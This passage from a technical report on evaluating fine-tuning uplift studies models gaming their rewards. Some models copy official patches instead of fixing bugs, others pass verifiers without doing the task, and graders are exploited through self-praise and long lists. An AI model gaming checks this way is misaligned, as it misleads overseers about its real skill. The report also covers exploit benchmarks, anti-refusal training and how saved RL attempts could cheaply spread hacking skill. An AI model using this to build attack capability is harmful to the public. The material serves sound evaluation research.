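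Comparing Pro with Flash, a smaller model that had similar RL, is more informative. Flash scores 95.1% on CyberGym, slightly higher than Pro. But on ExploitGym, where a model must turn a flaw into a working attack, Pro scores 17.8% and Flash only 6.0%. Two models can therefore be almost equally good at the task they practised but differ greatly on a harder task that builds on it.

In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to write plans for reproducing flaws. A second model, which they did not train, carried out the plans. The planner learned from 260 CyberGym tasks, and the researchers tested the two models together on 200 others.

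With GPT-5.5 carrying out the plans, the combination solved 84.5% of the test tasks. GPT-5.5 alone solved 23.5% in one attempt, and 77.0% when it had several attempts at each task and could use notes from its earlier failures. The trained planner therefore added about 7.5 points, or 15 tasks. Comparing the combination, which had several attempts, with GPT-5.5's single-attempt score would greatly exaggerate the benefit of training. Du and colleagues trained the planner with both SFT and RL, so the gain is the combined effect of the two.

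### Why these gains were larger than OpenAI's

The table compares the results for the small models. The "after" scores include any SFT as well as RL.

| Study | Test | Success means | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzsai and colleagues | Easy challenges like those in training | At least once in 8 attempts | 35% or 10% | 88–90% |
| Muzsai and colleagues | picoCTF | At least once in 8 attempts | 7% | 8–18% |
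| Kong and colleagues | AutoPenBench | At least once in 3 attempts | 3.0% | 24.2% |
| Kong and colleagues | Cybench | At least once in 3 attempts | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Normann and colleagues | Privilege escalation, mostly types from training | Average over single attempts | 40.8% | 93.3% |
| Xiaomi | Vulnerability reproduction, same mix as training | Average over single attempts | 5.7% | 47.0% |

The largest gains are on tests that closely resemble the training. In the most direct test of this, Normann and colleagues' final model succeeded in all 100 attempts at ten scenarios of types it had practised, but in only two of ten attempts at a scenario of a type withheld from training. This is strong evidence that the skill was narrow, although it rests on a single withheld type. Gemma 4 31B solved the withheld scenario in all ten attempts without this training, so the small model may also have lacked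 background knowledge that larger models have.

OpenAI's test of transfer was harder because the challenges were more difficult than those gpt-oss had trained on. The gain might have been larger on new challenges at the difficulty levels used in training.

Better basic tool use probably explains another part of the difference. Muzsai and colleagues measured this improvement, but not how much it contributed to the number of flags found. To find out, researchers could train a model to use the same tools on harmless problems and then test it on hacking exercises. gpt-oss probably had less to gain from learning the basics because it had already been trained with tools.

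The small models may also have gained more because they started with less skill, but none of these studies tested this by training several models of different ability on the same exercises. Lower starting skill may not always lead to larger gains. In two of the studies, RL still added about 15 points after SFT had raised the scores considerably. Very low skill can also prevent learning, which is why Muzsai and colleagues had to use easy challenges. The earlier RL that gpt-oss had received may matter more than its starting score.

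Another untested explanation is that the exercises were narrow. A model that practises ten types of weakness has practised most of what the privilege escalation benchmark requires. OpenAI's training challenges covered several areas of security, so its model had fewer chances to practise each skill. A study could test this by keeping the number of exercises fixed and varying how many types they cover.

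The results from small models suggest that a worst-case estimate should include specialised tools. An attacker who needs one well-defined job done many times may be able to train a cheap model for it, even if the original model is poor at the job. These studies provide much less evidence that the same training would produce a broadly capable hacker, and none of them tested whether a model could get through a defended network.

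### When a checkable reward is wrong

A program that assigns rewards can check only for certain signs of success, such as the right flag or a crash in the right place. Sometimes a model can produce these signs without doing the task, and RL then trains it to do so again.

Models can cheat by looking up the answer, which OpenAI tried to prevent by blocking websites with published solutions. Xiaomi had a similar problem when it trained models to repair old versions of public software. Some models passed the tests by downloading a newer version and copying the official repair instead of working it out from the bug report.

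This kind of copying is possible in public CTFs with fixed flags, but exercises with a new secret for every attempt, like those of Normann and colleagues, protect against it.

The check can also be faulty. CyberGym normally accepts an input if it crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired version. According to Xiaomi, this can reject a correct input when the official repair is incomplete, because the input may still crash the repaired version. Unrelated differences between the two versions can also change the result. Xiaomi corrected these faults before testing its models, so its CyberGym scores are not directly comparable with those of Du and colleagues, who used the benchmark's own feedback.

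Faulty rewards can bias a worst-case test in either direction. If the final test has the same fault as the training tasks, the model's score will exaggerate its skill. If the final test is sound, the score may be too low, because the model learned shortcuts during training instead of learning to hack. The bonus for fewer rounds had a similar effect in the privilege escalation study, even though the check for administrator access was sound.

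### An audit of five benchmarks

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. The tasks involve general command-line work, such as setting up software. Most are not hacking exercises, but they have the same basic design, in which a model enters commands and a program called a verifier checks the result.

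The researchers told three leading models to pass each check without doing the task, and did not show them the verifiers. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, which many developers use for testing, they succeeded on 47 of 89 (53%). A language model judged whether each pass was a cheat. The researchers checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand and found no legitimate passes that had been judged cheats.

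The 22% figure does not measure how often models cheat without being asked. It may also be lower than the true share of faulty tasks, since more attempts or stronger models might have found more shortcuts.

Zeng and colleagues then developed an automatic way to repair verifiers. They moved each verifier to a separate environment where the model being tested could not alter it. Over several rounds, one AI model searched for shortcuts and another tried to block them. After each change, the system checked that honest solutions still passed. The models that made the repairs were weaker than the ones that later tested those repairs.

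The repairs made cheating much harder. Claude Opus 5 had found shortcuts in 295 of the tasks chosen for repair. After the repairs, 201 of these (68%) withstood three further attempts. On 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, the share of Opus 5's cheating attempts that succeeded fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. When it could read the verifier's code, the share fell from 99.3% to 63.1%, so most attempts still succeeded.

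Honest attempts became slightly less likely to pass. Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts at the Terminal Bench tasks fell from 93.1% to 91.2%. The largest fall was 8 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on another set of tasks. When the researchers didn't check each repair, Opus 5's honest success rate on Terminal Bench fell to 71.2%, because some of the new verifiers rejected valid solutions.

Three failed attempts are also weak evidence that a task is safe for RL. If a shortcut works 10% of the time, three attempts will all miss it with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. An RL run may include thousands of attempts, giving the model many more chances to find the shortcut and be rewarded for it. Zeng and colleagues did not train a model on the repaired tasks, so they could not measure how much the repairs would reduce cheating during RL.

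Xiaomi did monitor cheating during training. Before its main run, it used an AI model to search the programming tasks for shortcuts, fixed them, and repeated the process until the model found no more. During training, a grading model gave no reward for attempts it confirmed as cheating, which stayed below 2% of the total. The true share may be higher because this figure includes only the cheating that the grader confirmed.

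## Rewards for biology answers that no program can check

In a hacking exercise, a program can check within seconds whether the model found the flag, but the equivalent check on an answer about laboratory work is to run the experiment, which takes hours at best and often weeks. RL needs far too many checks to run an experiment for each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) describes a medical training run in which the model made 16 attempts at each of 12,519 questions and went through the whole set five times, producing about a million answers that each needed a score.

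Trainers therefore reward something easier to check, and the model may learn to do well at that instead. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) argues that a plausible-looking protocol is not enough, and its benchmark includes real experiments. Running experiments is practical for a final test but not for scoring every attempt in training. Laboratory biology also has less ready-made material for training and testing than mathematics or programming. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 disciplines and found that those based on field work or bench experiments have few such resources for reasoning models.

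### Answer keys and planted errors

The easiest substitute to grade is a multiple-choice question, because a program only has to compare the model's letter with the answer key. The reward then depends only on the letter, so when the model guesses correctly, RL reinforces the guess along with whatever reasoning came before it. Ferdinan and colleagues cite a medical model that reached 95% accuracy although 68% of its reasoning was clinically incorrect.

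Trainers can also plant a mistake in an ordinary working protocol and ask the model to find and fix it. They know the answer because they made the change. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test of 2,000 such protocols with four types of error. A program checked that each protocol had a single error, and five biologists with doctorates reviewed a fifth of the set. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models they tested without extra software, did on each type of error.

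| Type of error | Example | Named the type correctly | Repair score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | No step to stop a labelling reaction before washing the cells | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| Vague instruction | "An appropriate amount" of buffer instead of an exact volume | 47.4% | 25.3 |
| Wrong value or reagent | Incubation at 4°C instead of 37°C | 79.4% | 61.2 |
| Inconsistent steps | Reagents for a different number of samples | 54.4% | 56.2 |

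A program can check whether the model named the right type of error. A correct repair can be worded in many ways, so Li and colleagues had two grading models score each repair 0, 1 or 2 and converted the average to a 100-point scale. A score of 38.9 means that the graders judged at most 38.9% of the repairs complete. For missing steps, the model was about twice as good at naming the error as at repairing it, which is what a scientist would need. A reward for naming the error would mostly train the model to name errors, not to repair them.

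The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that OpenAI asked the scientists who wrote TroubleshootingBench to change at least several steps of anything they had adapted from a publication, so that models would not rely on their memory of the published protocol.

Some evidence suggests that practice on planted errors helps with real ones. Li and colleagues collected 259 faulty protocols written by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. They gave their AI system a memory of lessons from 400 planted errors, without changing the model's weights. On the students' protocols, its accuracy in naming the error rose from 54.4% to 76.8%, and its repair score from 45.8 to 55.5. However, experts had kept only protocols with a clearly identifiable error, and a failed experiment often has several possible causes. Practice on planted errors also didn't bring gpt-oss up to expert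 level in OpenAI's biology run.

Another option is to compare a whole protocol with a reference version. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on ordinary biology this way in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*. Their program compares the number and order of the steps, the materials and the conditions, and it lowers the score of wordy answers. They chose fixed rules because they considered grading models too expensive for RL. But a procedure that differs from the reference may work just as well and still get a low score.

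### How a rubric turns an answer into a number

A rubric is more flexible. Each criterion on the list has a weight. In the simplest version, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total positive weight

Take a failed PCR. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) is a routine way to copy a stretch of DNA. Suppose a student's PCR produces nothing, and the positive control, a sample that should always work, fails too. The fault is probably in something the two tubes share. A rubric might have these criteria:

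- The answer names a faulty shared reagent as a cause (5 points).
- It suggests repeating the control with fresh reagents (3 points).
- It suggests checking the machine's temperature settings (2 points).

An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. An unranked list of every possible cause and remedy meets all three and scores 1.0, so RL would push the model towards writing such lists, even though they don't tell the student where to start.

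A penalty of 4 points for failing to say which cause is most likely would lower the list's score to (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6, while the focused answer would keep its 0.7. The penalty has to be larger than 3 points for the focused answer to win, because the list earned 3 more points than the focused answer. With a penalty of 2, the list would still win with 0.8.

Mahmoud and colleagues instead count an avoided penalty as points earned and divide by the total of all the weights, which gives the focused answer 11/14 and the list 10/14. Both formulas produce the same advantages in GRPO, so the choice between them doesn't matter there.

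Rubrics also give partial credit, which helps a model to start learning when none of its answers are fully right.

### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, with about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. Larger models used a reference answer to write a separate rubric for each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded the attempts. They mainly compared this with a reward in which the same grader marked each answer out of ten without a rubric.

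The best rubric method improved on this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%.

A smaller experiment helps to explain the improvement. It used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and a separate 1,000 for testing.

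| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by human experts | 34.8% |

Showing the grader a good reference answer added nearly eight points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another four. Much of the benefit therefore came from the expert knowledge in the reference answers. Someone without such answers could still use rubrics but would benefit less from them.

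GPT-4o-mini graded the models' answers both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. This can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice.

Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom worked on the earlier study, studied this problem directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the grader, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 mark the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the training grader had newly credited but all three stronger models rejected.

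| Measure | GPT-4o-mini, medicine | GPT-4o-mini, science | gpt-oss-120b, medicine | gpt-oss-120b, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the stronger models before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the stronger models rejected | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |
| Length of answers after training | 4.1 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |

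By this measure, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false at the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini. HealthBench scores are consistent with this. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the model's score peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, it reached about 32% and stayed near that level. Models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters gamed GPT-4o-mini in much the same way as the smallest model. Each result comes from a single training run.

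### Flattery and length

Grading models reward features that have little to do with an answer's quality, such as confident claims or tidy formatting. These biases are hard to study one at a time because they are mixed together and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) got around this by adding biases on purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B with a normal grader and a second one that gave a bonus for one irrelevant feature: certain words, a certain layout, a phrase of blessing, or praise of the answer itself.

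The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The damage was greatest when the bonus rewarded self-praise in medicine. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Normal rubric training raised that score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The researchers chose the bias and its size, so the result shows how a grader's bias toward self-praise could affect training, but not how strong that bias is in ordinary graders.

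How soon the model began gaming the reward also varied a lot. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for certain words after 116 steps, but took 478 steps to exploit the one for self-praise. It tended to exploit a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature often appeared in good answers anyway. A short trial run that shows no gaming is therefore weak evidence that a longer run won't show any.

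Length is a problem even when the grader applies the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare answers from the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b with answers from the original. The three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubrics, but chose the original's on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness and almost one for factual accuracy.

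The likely cause is the same as in the PCR example. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including certain content, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A longer answer is more likely to include both the content that earns points and errors.

The comparison may exaggerate the decline, because the models judging without a rubric were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. Still, the answers became much longer and contained more false claims, which is another reason to be cautious about high scores on Gryphon Free Response.

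### Specialist errors and unwritten skill

A grader can also be wrong about the subject. Graders tend to give credit wrongly more often than they withhold it wrongly, whereas random mistakes in both directions would mostly add noise to training. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected only 4.4%, judged against the stronger models. In medicine, it wrongly credited about half as large a share.

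Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrong credits into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer met only part of a criterion. In the PCR example, a grader might give credit for "repeat the control" when the criterion also requires fresh reagents. In the second, the grader filled in something the answer had left out. In the third, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. gpt-oss-120b made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

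They also compared the graders with human experts on about 3,200 judgements in each field. On a measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails, gpt-oss-120b and the three stronger models each scored about 80 out of 100, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The model being trained gamed GPT-4o-mini far more, despite the gap of only about five points. RL rewards answers that exploit a grader's mistakes, so a grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it will hold up in training.

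The rubrics can also have mistakes. One of the sample science questions in Gunjal and colleagues' paper is about the effect of "immulcifiers", which do not exist and are probably a garbling of "emulsifiers". The rubric, written by a larger model, gives 4 of its 24 positive points for explaining how immulcifiers work, so a model that correctly objected to the word could lose those points.

A rubric based on published text may omit some of the most important knowledge in laboratory work. Scientists learn by practice what a healthy culture looks like or which step usually goes wrong, and may never write it down. The rubric won't reward a model for knowing these things.

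One way to include more of this knowledge is to build tasks from scientists' own work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks based on changes that scientists made to published protocols during their experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. After informally reviewing the failures, the researchers concluded that models were relatively good at making inferences from evidence and worse at judging what an expert would consider the most likely cause or the best approach. The study has no human scores for comparison, and nobody tested the models' suggestions in a laboratory.

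### The same grader in training and testing

If evaluators use the same grading model for training and testing, the final score partly reflects whatever the trained model has learned about that grader's weaknesses. Held-out questions don't solve this, because a habit the grader wrongly rewards, such as answering with long lists, raises scores on new questions too.

Graders can disagree even about models that nobody has trained against them. Sivakumar and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to grade all nine models, including itself, and then had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 tasks. The two graders gave the same mark 81.2% of the time, but Claude was more generous, which raised the average score from 41.4% to 47.1%. Claude's own answers gained the most, rising 10.6 points to 65.6%. Claude may favour its own style, or its answers may have had more borderline points that a generous grader would credit.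 Claude ranked first with either grader, so the disagreement affected the models' scores but not which model came top.

In a worst-case test, evaluators often compare a score with a fixed expert baseline, so a ten-point shift could change the conclusion. A grader from a different company is a better check than another version of the same model, but it may share some of that model's weaknesses. Having human experts grade at least a sample of the answers would be a stronger check.

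### Remedies

A better grader gives the clearest improvement. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b greatly reduced the false credits. It also reduced the decline in overall quality by about half in medicine and about four fifths in science. Some decline remained because even a perfect grader can only apply the rubric it has.

Evaluators can also change the rubric during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ignored a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as an independent check. The table shows Claude's scores for their largest model, Qwen3-8B, in percent. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

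| Result | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Best score with the full rubric | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| Late score with the full rubric | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| Late score with about half the criteria dropped | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria recovered up to 7 points, but in science the score still fell far below its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a better model than continuing to train with criteria dropped. Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which attempts differed most. This did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the extra weight went to criteria that the model was already learning to game.

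Evaluators need a measure other than the training reward to decide when to stop training, because the reward usually keeps rising. They could pay for a stronger grader at intervals, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside grader. They let the model see the rubric while it answers, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answer without the rubric. As the model learns to cover the rubric's points unprompted, this probability moves closer to the answer's probability with the rubric. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the scores given by the stronger models.

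In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science when it could see the rubric, higher than any trained version scored without it. This is partly to be expected, because a rubric often reveals the answer. But the result also suggests that part of the gain from rubric training comes from learning which points to mention, many of which the model may already have known.

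Penalties could discourage long lists, but only if they target the mistakes that models actually make. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written penalty criteria, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that models have difficulty predicting the most important mistakes and that human experts may do better. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair faults in the rubrics before training begins, and its approach could be combined with the other methods.

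Trainers can also mix questions graded by rubric with ones that a program can check. A review, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes an experiment in which the mixture did better than either kind of reward alone. For laboratory work, the checkable questions could involve finding an error planted in a protocol. Long, vague answers would earn a model nothing extra on those questions.

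### What these results mean for hazardous biology

The studies of gaming described here all come from medicine, general science and instruction following. OpenAI's run on gpt-oss is the main public case of RL on hazardous biology. To avoid helping attackers, Wallace and colleagues share only high-level details of their method. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check how much the model learned to game its grader.

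There is some evidence that gaming was not the main source of the gains. After anti-refusal training, gpt-oss gained about as much on the multiple-choice Tacit Knowledge test as on Gryphon Free Response, and a longer answer can't raise a multiple-choice score.

The problem seen in the benign studies probably carries over to dangerous biology. Graders can be generous and rubrics one-sided on any subject, so evaluators should expect rubric scores to rise faster than practical skill. The size of the effect may be quite different, because the models in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. gpt-oss-120b is much larger and had already been through extensive RL. Graders may also know less about dangerous biology than about common illnesses, or refuse to mark the answers.

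Like a faulty program check, a bad rubric reward can make a model look safer than it is. If training against a weak grader stops producing real improvement after 200 steps, the final model will be less capable than one trained against a good grader. An attacker may be able to use the better grader, since gpt-oss-120b is free to download. A low score after rubric training is therefore reassuring only if the evaluators show that their grader was accurate and that they tested the model at its best point in training. Rubrics also work better with expert reference answers, so this kind of training is more useful to a group with biological expertise than to a novice.

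The most convincing evidence of a real gain would be improvement on a kind of test that training did not reward, graded by human experts who do not know which model wrote each answer. Evaluators could also estimate the bias safely by training a model on ordinary laboratory work and having people carry out a sample of its protocols. If the rubric scores rose much more than the number of successful experiments, evaluators would have a rough idea of how much to discount a similar rise in scores on hazardous biology.

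## Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning at similar cost

Most experiments described so far used RL, sometimes after SFT. An attacker with a fixed budget could choose either method, so an evaluator who tries only the weaker one will underestimate the worst case. Published results rarely show which one is weaker, because the two methods have different kinds of costs and few studies count all of them.

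### What counts as similar cost

Researchers most often report the amount of computing, either as hours on a particular chip or as floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual calculations that the chip performs. The number of tokens generated also matters. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that generating attempts is particularly expensive because a language model writes its tokens one after another. Expert labour is a third cost, which goes into example answers in SFT and into tasks and reliable ways to score them in RL.

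The last cost is access to a stronger model whose answers the trainers can copy. That model may have cost millions of dollars to train, but if its weights are free to download, the trainers pay only to run it.

Suppose one team trains a model with RL on 300 tasks. The model makes 16 attempts at each task and writes 50,000 tokens per attempt, so one pass through the tasks generates 300 × 16 × 50,000 = 240 million tokens. Another team uses SFT on 1,000 saved successful attempts of the same length and goes through them three times. Its training run processes 150 million tokens, but a model also had to generate the saved attempts. If that model succeeds 25% of the time, it needs 4,000 attempts to get 1,000 successes, which adds another 200 million tokens.

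*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the common rule of thumb that generating a token takes about 2 FLOPs per model parameter and training on it takes about 6. RL does both with every token, for a total of about 8. The table applies this rule to the two teams.

| | Tokens generated | Tokens processed in training | FLOPs per parameter of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
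| RL | 240 million | 240 million | 1.92 billion |
| SFT on examples that already exist | 0 | 150 million | 0.90 billion |
| SFT on examples from a model of the same size | 200 million | 150 million | 1.30 billion |
| SFT on examples from a model five times as large | 200 million | 150 million | 2.90 billion |

In this case, RL therefore costs about twice as much as SFT if someone has already published the training examples, but a third less if a much larger model has to write them first. RL also needs a score for every attempt, which adds to the cost when a grading model has to read each answer. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) recommends that researchers separately report the compute used for making attempts, updating the model and scoring.

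Developers split compute between SFT and RL in very different proportions. *mSFT* (2026) estimates that SFT took about 3% of the compute used on the open model OLMo 2 after pretraining. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, the SFT stage used twice as much compute as the RL stage that followed. Neither figure includes the cost of producing the SFT examples.

### Copying a stronger model

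*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the two methods on the same starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained one version directly with RL and the other by distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek R1. The distilled version went through about 800,000 examples from R1 two or three times. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition math problems, the RL version scored 47.0% and the distilled version 72.6%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports DeepSeek's general conclusion that its distilled models did better than the smaller models it trained directly with RL.

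DeepSeek did not match the costs. R1 is a much larger model that had been through large-scale RL, so the distilled version benefited from far more compute than its own training used. The result is still relevant to attackers because DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone who distilled R1 could get the benefit of that RL without paying for it.

Like other SFT, ordinary distillation may not teach the student how to recover from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a method that avoids this problem. The student makes its own attempts, as in RL, and the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. This gives the student thousands of scores per attempt, compared with one in RL with a pass-or-fail reward.

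The AI company cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, who tried both methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT:

| Further training | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |
| RL | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |

RL and supervised fine-tuning did not use equal compute here either. RL used ten times as many GPU hours and still scored lower. As with DeepSeek, the figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

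Thinking Machines then ran its own comparison of on-policy distillation with ordinary SFT. After SFT on 400,000 examples, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 60% on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The company estimates that SFT would have needed about 2 million examples to reach the same score. This would have taken 9 times as much compute as distillation if the examples already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher model had to generate them. The company also estimates that the Qwen team's RL run used about as much compute as SFT on 2 million examples.

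If both estimates are right, RL and ordinary SFT achieve similar results (about 68% and 70%) at similar cost when a good teacher is available. The evidence of a tie is weak, though. The 70% for SFT is an extrapolation, since nobody trained the model on 2 million examples, and converting the RL run's cost into an equivalent amount of SFT requires assumptions about how efficiently each team used its chips.

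### Copying the results of an RL run

In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with RL and then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer training steps and with 50 to 100 times less compute. The company interprets this to mean that RL uses most of its compute searching for strategies that work, and that learning a strategy takes little compute once it has been found.

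Sheng and colleagues tested this idea with ordinary SFT. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on mathematics for 1,000 steps of RL and saved every attempt. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the saved attempts in their original order. They included the wrong answers and didn't label which answers were right.

The copy's scores stayed close to the RL model's throughout training, with average gaps of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks. The copy imitated wrong answers as well as right ones, but it improved because the attempts came from a steadily improving model, so the share of right answers rose from batch to batch. When the researchers reversed the order of the batches, the copy's score on a mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 steps, then fell back to 57% as it imitated earlier and earlier attempts.

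Training the copy repeatedly on only the last of the 1,000 batches was often enough to match the final RL model. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles, the original model was 71.9 points behind the RL model, and training on the last batch alone reduced the gap to 0.9 points. A smaller model, with 360 million parameters, needed the last 50 batches to get equally close on a test of school mathematics.

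The cost of SFT on saved attempts leaves out the RL run that produced them, so this does not compare the two methods at equal cost. But if a well-funded group trained an open-weight model to hack and published a few thousand of its attempts, others could probably reproduce much of the gain with cheap SFT on the same starting model, without paying for RL themselves. Evaluators who carry out malicious fine-tuning should therefore guard the saved attempts almost as carefully as the trained weights.

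The experiments by Sheng and colleagues used small models and short problems. Nobody has shown that one batch would be enough for an exercise that takes fifty commands.

### RL and SFT without a teacher

In another form of SFT, the trainers let the model make many attempts, discard the failures and train it to imitate the successes. This method needs the same tasks and checking program as RL, so it allows a much fairer comparison.

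Many researchers expect RL to outperform SFT because of results like those in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which trained models on tasks with one set of rules and tested them with another. In a navigation task, for example, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". A model that scored 80.8% under the new rules before training scored 91.8% after RL but only 1.3% after SFT. The study plots scores against training compute, so the methods can be compared at similar amounts. But both started from a model that had already been through SFT, which the study found necessary to make the model's output format stable enough for RL. The result therefore supports using RL after SFT but provides little evidence about RL alone.

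The collapse to 1.3% also reflects the SFT examples, which all followed a single set of rules. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes RL's advantage to the data it learns from. With GRPO, a model learns only from tasks on which its attempts have mixed results, so training concentrates on tasks of medium difficulty. If that explains the advantage, SFT should match RL when trainers select the same tasks for it.

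Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested this prediction in the best-matched comparison of the two methods so far. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on puzzles such as taking the numbers from 7 to 32, keeping those divisible by 7, changing them in a few steps and adding them up. A program can check each answer exactly. There were three sets of training tasks: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 tasks in the mixed set that the untrained model sometimes solved. On the first two sets, each method had 19,200 attempts to learn from. The model made these attempts throughout training for RL and before training for SFT.

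The table shows accuracy on 300 new puzzles, averaged over three training runs. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

| Training tasks | RL | SFT on the model's own successes | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 74.3% | 65.9% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 78.8% | 69.6% | 9.2 |
| Sometimes solved | 77.8% | 66.9% | 10.9 |

RL outperformed SFT on every set, and selecting medium-difficulty tasks did not help SFT. Chaudhry had predicted before training that this selection would close most of the gap with RL. SFT scored 2.7 points lower on the selected tasks than on the full mixed set, although a difference of that size could be noise.

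Chaudhry gave SFT and RL the same tasks and number of attempts, but not the same amount of training. By the rule of 6 and 8 FLOPs per token, SFT on the easy tasks used almost three times as much compute as RL, even without counting the compute for generating its attempts, and still performed worse. On the mixed tasks, RL probably used more compute, which could explain part of its lead. Chaudhry also tried nine combinations of settings for SFT on each set of tasks and only one for RL, which should have favoured SFT.

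Most of RL's gain came from hard puzzles. The untrained model solved 29.0% of these, the SFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the RL models between 40.7% and 58.0%. SFT had little chance to raise the solve rate on hard puzzles because it trained on the model's own successes, and a model succeeds mostly at easy tasks. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 saved successes came from hard puzzles. Capping the number of examples per task could reduce this imbalance, but Chaudhry did not test that.

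The SFT model also learned only from attempts made before it had improved. When Chaudhry repeated the process three times, with the newest model making each round of attempts, SFT recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Chaudhry notes that SFT on successes came close to RL in earlier studies where the model made new attempts at every step. Much of the difference between the methods may therefore come from how often the trainers collect new attempts. Collecting them more often also brings the cost of SFT closer to that of RL.

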